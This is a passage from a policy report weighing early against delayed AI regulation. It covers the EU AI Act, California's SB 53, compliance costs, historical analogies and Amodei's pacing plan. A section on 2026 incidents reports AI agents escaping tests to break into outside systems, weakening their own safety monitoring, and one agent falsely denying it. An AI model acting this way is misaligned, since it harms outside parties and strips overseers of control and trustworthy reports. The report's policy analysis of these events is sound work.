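Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, and the right one may differ from product to product.

| What the models disagree about | The assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman favour slow adoption, while Gans often favours faster adoption | Whether people can discover the danger without using the technology, and whether they can stop using it |
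| Gans ranks liability highest, while Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a trial followed by approval | Whether developers and regulators agree about the probability of harm |
| Gans ranks bans below taxes, but not if the harm is very large | Whether the technology could ever be worth more than the harm it does |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a fixed limit in one case and a moving one in another | Whether the regulator learns anything for itself |

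The case for early rules is stronger when a harm is large, hard to reverse and detectable before release, while the case for waiting is stronger when the harm is modest, firms can withdraw the product, and only real use will reveal the problem. Much of what people fear from AI meets some conditions from each list, such as a very large harm that no existing test can find. In that case, the right choice depends on whether a small trial would reveal the harm safely.

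### Rivals, captured regulators and rules that never lapse

In all of these models, a single government controls how fast the technology spreads. In reality, a firm in another country may release it anyway. If the harm crosses borders, a country that tests first gives up 10 in the first period and still suffers the harm. If the harm stays abroad, the country can learn from the foreign release without suffering the harm, so waiting becomes more attractive. The argument that America can't risk slowing down because of China depends partly on which case is closer to the truth. Guerreiro and colleagues note that international cooperation is essential when AI systems cause harm across borders.

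The regulators in the models also want what is best for the public. An established company might persuade a real regulator to demand long trials from newcomers and short ones from itself, much as phone companies used the FCC's hearings to delay their competitors. Guerreiro and colleagues call this kind of capture a significant risk but don't include it in their calculations. Capture is a bigger problem for approval and moving limits than for liability, because those two approaches give officials more decisions that a company can try to influence.

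Finally, this analysis assumes that regulators lift their restrictions as soon as the evidence allows. Real rules often last much longer, as the export limits on encryption did. Suppose the harm in the two-period example is 150, so that releasing now is worth 4. Testing first is worth 9 only if the government is certain to allow a safe technology in the second period. If the chance of that is q, testing is worth 9q, which is more than 4 only if q is above 44%. A government could raise q by giving the rule an expiry date, but a dangerous technology might then reach the market if testing took longer than planned.

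## What the first AI laws have cost and achieved

Governments have been passing laws on AI since 2024, so the debate no longer relies only on evidence from regulating older technologies. But the record is short, and the part of the EU's AI Act that covers most businesses has not yet taken effect.

### What is in force in December 2026

Some AI laws apply to developers, who build the models, and others apply to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI in their work. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan is a deployer.

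| Law | Who it reaches | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, including frontier developers | Documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments and incident reports | Applied from August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mainly companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring and lending | Risk management, records and human oversight | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
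| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar duties, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier law | Frontier developers | Similar duties | Passed in mid-2026 |

The European dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU's bans on a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, already apply to both developers and deployers.

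California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) describes as risks that could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

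None of these laws requires frontier developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Brookings points out that California chose to require disclosure rather than limit what models can do.

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. Developers and deployers of AI that helps make important decisions about people must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law therefore focuses more on uses such as hiring than on frontier models. In 2025 the legislature delayed its start from February 2026 to the end of June.

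The federal government has tried to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that have them. The order can't override a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

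Illinois passed its law after the order and modeled it on New York's and California's. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws together could become a national standard in practice, though federal challenges might still succeed.

### Forecasts of compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021 and cover its rules for high-risk systems. A team led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, made one for the European Commission, which was proposing the law. The team listed the tasks the draft law required and estimated how long each would take. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, it put the extra cost at up to about €29,000, or 17%. The Commission's own estimate was €9,000–14,500 including verification, or 5–9%.

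In the same year the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, used the 17% to forecast a cost of €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the Center had applied the figure to all spending on AI, although the Commission expected only 5–15% of systems to count as high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the total to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion, if the rest of the calculation is right. The 17% was also an estimate for a firm that was doing none of the required work already.

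The Center also said a firm with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to sell one high-risk system, which may be more worrying than its other figure. Most of the money would go toward setting up a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking a product. Many makers of medical devices and machinery already have one, but a young software company probably doesn't.

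Nobody can compare these forecasts with actual costs until the high-risk rules take effect. The forecasts, like most estimates of compliance costs, also leave out products that firms never develop because of the rules.

Rules for frontier developers are probably cheap to follow. If SB 53 required 20 extra staff at $300,000 each a year, the total of $6 million would be 1.2% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold and 0.06% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A developer would lose more money if its framework obliged it to delay a model, but developers write their own frameworks.

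### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have released several AI products later in the EU than in the US:

| Product | US release | EU release | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | Unpredictable regulation, mainly over the use of personal data in training |
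| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason |

These delays were real, but they are poor evidence against the AI Act. Bard reached Europe before the Act was law. Apple and Meta were concerned about other laws, and Sora was also unavailable at first in Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply. Joshua Levine writes in a 2025 Cato Institute paper that the Act is already dissuading leading developers from launching in Europe. These four cases don't support that claim, but they do support a broader complaint about the combined burden of European digital law.

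The cost of a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. If 50 million Europeans would have valued Bard at €5 a month and had no alternative, a four-month wait would have cost them €1 billion. But most of them could use ChatGPT. If Bard was worth only €0.50 a month more to them than ChatGPT, the loss was €100 million. The loss would be much larger if every developer held back the same kind of product.

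### Do rules cost more than doubts about the rules?

Levine's main argument is about opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when a law blocks a project. A factory that needed approval for each new task it gave an AI model would lose much of the speed that made the model worth buying. Start-ups would suffer more than large companies, which have lawyers to deal with the rules, and different rules in every state would make the problem worse.

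The reasoning is sound, but Levine doesn't estimate what any state law costs. The main evidence is a comparison of the US with Europe. Thirty-six of the world's 50 largest technology companies are American and three are European, and American start-ups raised 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. The AI Act only entered into force in August 2024, so it can't explain much of the 2023 gap. The GDPR could explain some of it, but its measured effect on investment was small compared with the gap.

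Levine also cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2–10%. To compare that with the cost of a law, we would need to know how much of the gain the law prevents. If AI would add $100 billion to a state's economy and a law prevented 1% of that, the law would cost $1 billion.

Counting bills also exaggerates the burden. State lawmakers introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law, and many of those ordered a study or dealt with fake images. Levine names only Colorado and Utah as having regulated models by then, and largely approves of Utah's law. Colorado's law requires reasonable care and written assessments, which is much less than proof of safety, though the paper describes it as prohibiting innovations that nobody has shown to be safe.

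*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a Brookings commentary, argues that not knowing what the rules are, or how officials will apply them, hurts firms more than the rules themselves. In a hypothetical example of how uncertainty can delay investment, a firm can spend $10 million on a product that will bring in $13 million before compliance costs. If it waits a year, it will know the rules but lose 10% of its profit.

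| Compliance cost | Value of investing now | Value of waiting | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million for certain | $0.5 million | $0.45 million | Invests now |
| Nothing or $5 million, equally likely | $0.5 million | $1.35 million | Waits |
| $5 million for certain | −$2 million | Nothing | Never invests |

The average compliance cost is the same in the first two rows, but uncertainty makes the firm wait, because it can then drop the project if the strict rule arrives. Clarity alone does not ensure investment, since the strict but well-understood rule in the last row stops it altogether.

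The studies behind the Brookings commentary support a weaker claim than its title. The best is Stern's work on medical devices, in which approval times fell once the FDA explained what evidence it wanted. This shows that clear guidance helps, but every firm in the study still had to win approval, so the study can't tell us whether uncertainty burdens firms more than the approval requirement does. Another study concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which affects firms through the cost of borrowing. A third, covering 61 countries, found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets after the GDPR took effect. The law's requirements could have caused that fall as easily as uncertainty about them could.

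Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen make a stronger argument when they criticise Trump's order. A company that has prepared for a state law now has to guess whether the law will survive in court. Congress could end that doubt by passing one national law, whether strict or lenient.

Neither paper measures what an AI law has done to investment or to the number of start-ups, and it would be hard to study this well so soon. The EU's high-risk rules have not begun, and SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that also sell everywhere else, so there is no obvious comparison group. Investors may already be reacting to rules they expect, but AI investment has changed so fast for other reasons that a before-and-after comparison would be almost useless. Cochrane's claim that state direction "is killing tech in Europe" goes well beyond the evidence on AI laws.

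### Safety frameworks that companies must follow

The benefits are no easier to measure. Counting published safety frameworks would overstate the laws' effect, because companies were writing them before any law required it. Anthropic published one in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do the same. SB 53 mainly allowed the state to enforce commitments that companies could previously drop.

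In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework to meet the requirements of California's AI safety law. The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks, including loss of human control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, says OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It tested the models under an older framework of its own, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

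The law led OpenAI to make a new commitment, but OpenAI may not have kept it. An outside group could spot the problem only because the document was public, which is a real but modest benefit of disclosure. The campaign group ARI had predicted roughly this reliance on outsiders. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

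Another weakness of punishing companies for breaking their own rules is that they can write weak ones. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune. A company that promises less has less to violate, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

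### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This looks like the kind of event that an incident-reporting law should cover, but California officials said that it did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

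SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside both categories.

California lawmakers had anticipated this kind of event, but the law in force at the time of the hack didn't cover it. In 2024, two years before the hack, the legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which treated a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if doing so clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The hack might have met that broader test, though OpenAI could have disputed the degree of risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says Newsom should have signed the first one.

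Critics of SB 1047 complained that its fixed threshold could become obsolete, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The bill would also have exposed developers to more liability, whereas later state bills focused on transparency. Political compromise made SB 53 cheaper to comply with but also less useful.

OpenAI responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack changed the company's position, so we can't credit the law with that change. The public also can't tell how many incidents companies have reported to the state, because California won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

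Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report with more than a dozen contributors, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. (One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.) That is a sensible aim when officials know little, and people who usually distrust regulation support it too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a reporting rule helps officials notice a danger sooner only if its definition of an incident includes early, less harmful ones, because officials would probably already know about an incident that had killed people.

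California has begun to respond. Governor Newsom recently signed laws that set up a state register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to check AI models. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed wider incident reporting, among other changes.

### Europe starts asking questions

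The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can test a model itself, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), a less reliable source, dates the requests to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

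The EU AI Office also asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the Office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If the companies' answers contain more than those disclosures did, the law will have produced new information.

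The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one incident, the OpenAI agent's escape, happened during a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Lawmakers in Brussels, like those in Sacramento, seem to have worried more about what a model would do after release than before it.

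A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement made public so far consists of questions. The questions may have made developers more careful, but it is hard to point to an accident that the Act or any of the state laws has prevented. The rules on frontier developers have probably held back little innovation and prevented little harm, so both L and s look small in the inequality from the start of this report.

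### Fast progress under light rules

AI has improved very quickly since 2024 in mathematics, coding and other areas. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra at its highest level for cyber risk, meaning the model could carry out advanced attacks by itself. Supporters of regulation sometimes cite such progress as proof that rules don't slow innovation.

AI progress so far shows little about the effect of these laws, because most of it came before they had any force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission couldn't enforce the EU's rules until that August. The rules are also light, so we can learn almost nothing from them about what a licence or a long trial before release would do.

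A small slowdown in AI progress could not be detected from the trend alone. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every eight months without rules, so that it grows eightfold in two years. If rules lengthened the doubling time by 5%, to 8.4 months, it would grow about 7.2-fold instead. The final level would be about a tenth lower, but progress would still look very fast.

Continued progress in AI models is evidence against the prediction that any law aimed at frontier developers would halt the industry. It also supports the argument against waiting to regulate, since waiting would have carried little risk only if models had stopped improving and nothing much more dangerous had arrived in the meantime.

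### What Europe's postponement says about undoing a law

The EU postponed a major part of its AI Act six days before it was due to start. The delay tests the argument, made by opponents of early rules, that mistakes last because they are hard to undo. The Act's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems should have started on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and the amendment took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

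The Commission had first wanted to link the new start date to the availability of technical standards and other support tools, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). The law sets general duties, and companies need standards to know how to meet them. Lawmakers had set the original deadline without knowing when the standards would be ready. The rules for general-purpose models had a similar problem, because the code of practice that explains them was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, three weeks before the rules applied.

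The postponement is therefore some evidence that lawmakers misjudged how long implementation would take, and also evidence against the strongest version of premise 4, that early mistakes stay in place. In the formula for the expected loss from a mistaken rule, p × ℓ × T, the correction time T was about two years from the Act's entry into force, and the yearly damage ℓ was small because the rules had not yet taken effect. Still, companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they had to, and others went months without knowing which deadline would apply.

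But postponing a rule is much easier than repealing it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement describes some lasting changes, such as exempting machinery from direct application of the Act, but most of the high-risk duties survive. The delay only postpones any harm from badly designed duties, and it makes people who apply for jobs and loans wait 16 months longer for any protection the duties provide. The amendment also banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, so amending an early law can make it stricter as well as looser.

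The GDPR, by contrast, was still hard to change eight years after it took effect. By then, regulators and campaigners were defending it, and companies had built their systems around it. Hardly anyone yet depended on the high-risk rules. Colorado also postponed its law before it took effect. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that lawmakers can correct an early rule most easily between passing it and enforcing it. A long gap helps only if they use the time to find out what compliance would involve.

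## How far the historical cases apply to frontier AI

The first AI laws are too new and too lenient to show what stricter ones would do, so people on both sides still argue by analogy with older technologies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Others want AI to develop as openly as the early internet did, and Cochrane prefers the example of the steam engine. Frontier AI resembles each of these in some ways, and each resemblance supports a different policy.

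| Feature | Frontier AI | Closest past case | What that case favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | A stronger model every few months | Encryption | Rules that officials can revise quickly |
| Breadth of use | One model can write poems, code and legal letters | Electricity, the internet | Separate rules for each use |
| Number of developers | A handful at the frontier | Nuclear reactors, cars | Rules for the developers |
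| Visibility of harm | Break-ins come to light fairly soon; effects on jobs and minds may take years | Boilers for break-ins, leaded petrol for slow effects | Waiting, but only if someone independent is watching |
| Reversibility of harm | A company can switch off a model on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded | Drugs for the former, leaded petrol for the latter | Tests before anyone publishes a dangerous model |
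| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the developers | Leaded petrol | Compulsory reporting and outside tests |
| Ease of moving abroad | Software crosses borders easily; large data centres don't | Encryption for software, nuclear power for data centres | Controls on equipment and sales instead of on software |

Critics of regulation most often mention the speed of AI progress, and developers agree that it is fast. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write one sensible line of code four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A fixed technical limit would become as outdated as the 40-bit limit on encryption did.

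But fast change also makes it easier to avoid one of the worst problems of nuclear regulation, which was that rules changed during construction. Pielke proposed saving the less urgent changes for the next plant, which might be ten years away. The next frontier model is usually less than a year away, so a regulator can hold a new requirement until then without leaving a known weakness in place for long, and nobody has to redo finished work.

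Rules are easier to enforce while there are few developers, but that may not last, because each level of ability gets cheaper to reach. A developer that moved its data centres out of the United States would still want American customers, so it would have to follow American rules on what it sold them, just as foreign firms follow the GDPR. This weakens the objection that developers can easily move abroad. A foreign model that anyone can download is harder to regulate, because its developer may have no customers or offices in the country that wants to regulate it.

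I would give the most weight to who holds the evidence, because that matters as much when regulators wait as when they act early. Cochrane's policy of dealing with problems as they occur depends on officials finding out about them.

### Three futures and three models of governance

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2024, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that the best comparison depends on how AI develops:

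- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is a useful model. An international agency could inspect the equipment and share the benefits with countries that agree not to build their own.
- If the risks are small, governments can follow the example of the internet. They would fund research that companies neglect and leave most standards to engineers.
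- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, governments should look to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies agreed on rules together. Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls, which set national security against the economy and tried to restrict software that people could copy.

Frontier models mostly fit the first description, because training one takes a huge number of specialised chips. But an ability can move from the first description to the third. If the computation needed to reach it keeps falling about tenfold every two years, hundreds of companies may be able to build in a few years what only a few can build today. Controls on equipment would then only delay its spread. That delay might still be worthwhile if people used it to strengthen the defences of banks and hospitals.

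Vermeer also argues that a pause works only if the people who have to observe it agree on the danger. The scientists who paused DNA research in the 1970s were a small group with a narrow safety question. Gene editing of human embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, against Chinese regulations, and other researchers who knew of the work had not stopped it. The 2023 call for a pause in AI also failed, since even many of its signatories ignored it.

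Vermeer thought that a serious incident might produce more agreement, and by September 2026 there was some agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday. The White House did not join them. Several leading AI companies are now asking for limits that the administration is resisting, whereas in the encryption case companies resisted limits that the government wanted. The encryption limits failed partly because the industry opposed them, so their failure is weaker evidence about whether limits on AI would work.

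Vermeer is cautious about all of these comparisons. His report ends with the researcher Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the nuclear comparison is a mistake. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI instead with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work even when a better tool exists. They would rather strengthen the defences of likely targets, such as the filters that catch fraudulent email, than restrict who may build a powerful model.

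If they are right, existing regulators can regulate each use of AI separately. A medicines agency would judge an AI tool that reads scans, and a financial regulator would judge one that grants loans. Each already knows what harm looks like in its own field. Vermeer's report lends this view some support, since it also describes AI as many applications with different users and risks. The history of the EU's AI Act supports it too, because the list of risky uses lasted much better than the assumptions about the technology.

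This approach works less well for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, before it is used in medicine or lending, no medical or financial regulator is responsible for it. Correcting a flaw separately in every use can also waste effort. If 10,000 businesses rely on one model, each might have to find and work around a flaw that the developer could correct once.

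A government could combine approaches. It could leave AI in hiring and lending to the regulators who already oversee those fields, and have a specialised agency deal with the few dangers that arise before anyone uses a model for a particular job. The case for that agency depends on whether those dangers are real.

### What the models did in 2026

Until recently, most arguments about losing control of AI relied on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of catastrophic AI risk were less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear war. This year's incidents provide some of the missing detail, although none was a catastrophe.

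Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had told them they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake gave them access to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its own mistake and the models' behaviour. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate incident.

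By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. One of OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

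People can reasonably read this record as reassuring. The known damage was small, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Several of the incidents happened in tests meant to find dangerous behaviour. The companies investigated and published what they found, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September. This looks like the learning from experience that Cochrane recommends.

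The delay before outsiders found out is less reassuring. In September, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that the companies had not been "fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They want government to set binding standards and independent auditors to check compliance. These groups campaign for regulation, but the Medicare case supports their complaint, because the government couldn't react in real time to a break-in it learned about three months later.

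Both readings can be right. The companies seem to have limited the damage in the cases we know about, but officials still depended on the companies to tell them about the incidents. We also can't tell how many incidents nobody noticed. The two cases of weakened monitoring make this uncertainty more serious, because companies would use monitoring to detect incidents.

The incidents therefore refute the claim that loss of control is purely speculative, but they don't establish how likely a disaster is. A model that breaks into a website because it misjudges a test is very different from one that humans can't stop. The record supports compulsory reporting more strongly than it supports any particular limit on development. If companies had to report such cases within days, officials would have better evidence for deciding on stronger measures.

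### Amodei's plan and its precedents

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, explains that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Each of the five has at least a rough precedent:

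| Proposal | Closest precedent | What the precedent suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Leaded petrol, where officials had no such duty to rely on | Cheap, and useful if outsiders can check the answers |
| Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block training or release | Device approval; construction permits for nuclear plants | Worth most while a product is new, and slow if nobody knows what evidence the regulator wants |
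| Outside evaluators working inside the companies | Steamboat inspectors | Companies should not choose or pay their own inspectors |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | The pause in DNA research | Useful if people investigate during the wait |
| No training or release of models that pass set levels of ability without matching safeguards | Car exhaust limits | Works if the agency can measure the right thing and firms can't cheat on the test |

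The power to block training goes well beyond anything in the AI laws now in force. Parekh describes the plan as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no immediate danger. Drug and device regulators mainly decide what firms may sell, so the nuclear construction permit is a closer match, and nuclear regulation is not an encouraging example. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Settling the requirements before training starts would also help, because a company forced to stop halfway has already spent much of the training budget.

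Anthropic has begun to follow part of its own plan. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, which is more outside scrutiny than the law requires. But the arrangement is voluntary, and other companies might decline to do the same. The boiler law of 1838 failed partly because owners could pick a lenient inspector. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants to bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss.

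OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on AI capabilities, which developers would raise only after proving their safeguards, but named no government role or means of enforcement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI does support independent audits.

### What a 90-day wait would cost

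The waiting period is the easiest part of the plan to put a number on. Start with a finished model, and suppose that each new generation takes G days to build, that the developer must first wait W days, and that it can do no useful work during the wait. Four generations then take

4 × (G + W)

If each generation takes 12 months plus a 90-day wait, four generations take 4 × (365 + 90) = 1,820 days, or about five years instead of four.

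| Time to build each generation | Four generations without a wait | Four generations with a 90-day wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 years | 5 years | 25% |
| 6 months | 2 years | 3 years | 49% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 99% |

The wait adds about a year to every four generations of models, however fast they are developed, so it slows development proportionally more when development is faster. This suits Amodei's aim of preventing recursive self-improvement, in which each model quickly builds a better one and people can't keep up.

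Developers would lose less time than that because they could work during the wait. Under Amodei's proposal, they couldn't use the new model to improve the abilities of the next one, but they could use older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a developer lost all of that help for 90 days, it would work at about half speed and lose about 45 days of progress. Over four generations, that comes to about six months, but the loss should be smaller because older models would still help. It will grow if newer models do a much larger share of the research.

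Anthropic's own experiment is much milder. The company will wait 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that it might take six more generations to reach a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, so on that assumption he is right that the experiment would cause little delay.

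Even 90 days may be too short, depending on what testers could learn in that time. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. We can learn little from that number about how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a delay can be useful if a company moves people onto safety work, which a fixed wait doesn't guarantee. The law could instead end the wait when the developer has passed certain tests, though this would require tests that people trust.

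### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, usually by keeping out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) interprets the companies' appeals as an admission that they don't trust themselves with what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes that column and adds that the companies may just want to protect their market position.

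The suspicion that companies use regulation to hold back competitors has plenty of historical support. Phone companies used American regulators to delay rivals for years. The fixed costs of AI audits and evaluators would also burden small firms most, as the GDPR's paperwork seems to have done.

A lot depends on which companies the law covers. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This is a good objection because ordinary models keep passing a fixed threshold, as the EU has already found. It supports using a threshold that moves or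 one based on company size. Other lawmakers have tried accounting for size in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would give larger developers more duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Several parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period hurts the leader more than the companies behind it, which get time to catch up. Amodei also opposes two things an established company would normally want from a federal law. He would let states pass stricter rules, and he writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

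The charge fits better if all the leading companies slow down together. Each can then spend less on the race without losing its place. That could improve safety, but cartels work the same way, and customers would face higher prices and wait longer for new products. An outside agency with its own experts could reduce this danger by deciding when to lift the limits, but it would attract lobbying, particularly if it judged each model's abilities case by case.

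Sacks has also argued that the companies don't need a law. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to go ahead, since Anthropic and its rivals were the frontier. This reply is weak because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so its voluntary limits will usually be weaker than the ones its leaders would accept for everybody. Anthropic, for example, later adopted a wait of 14 days, although Amodei thinks the right wait is 60 to 90.

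The motives behind the plan don't determine whether it is good. In the 1920s, airlines asked for licences partly to get rid of cheap and careless competitors, but the licences probably made flying safer anyway.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

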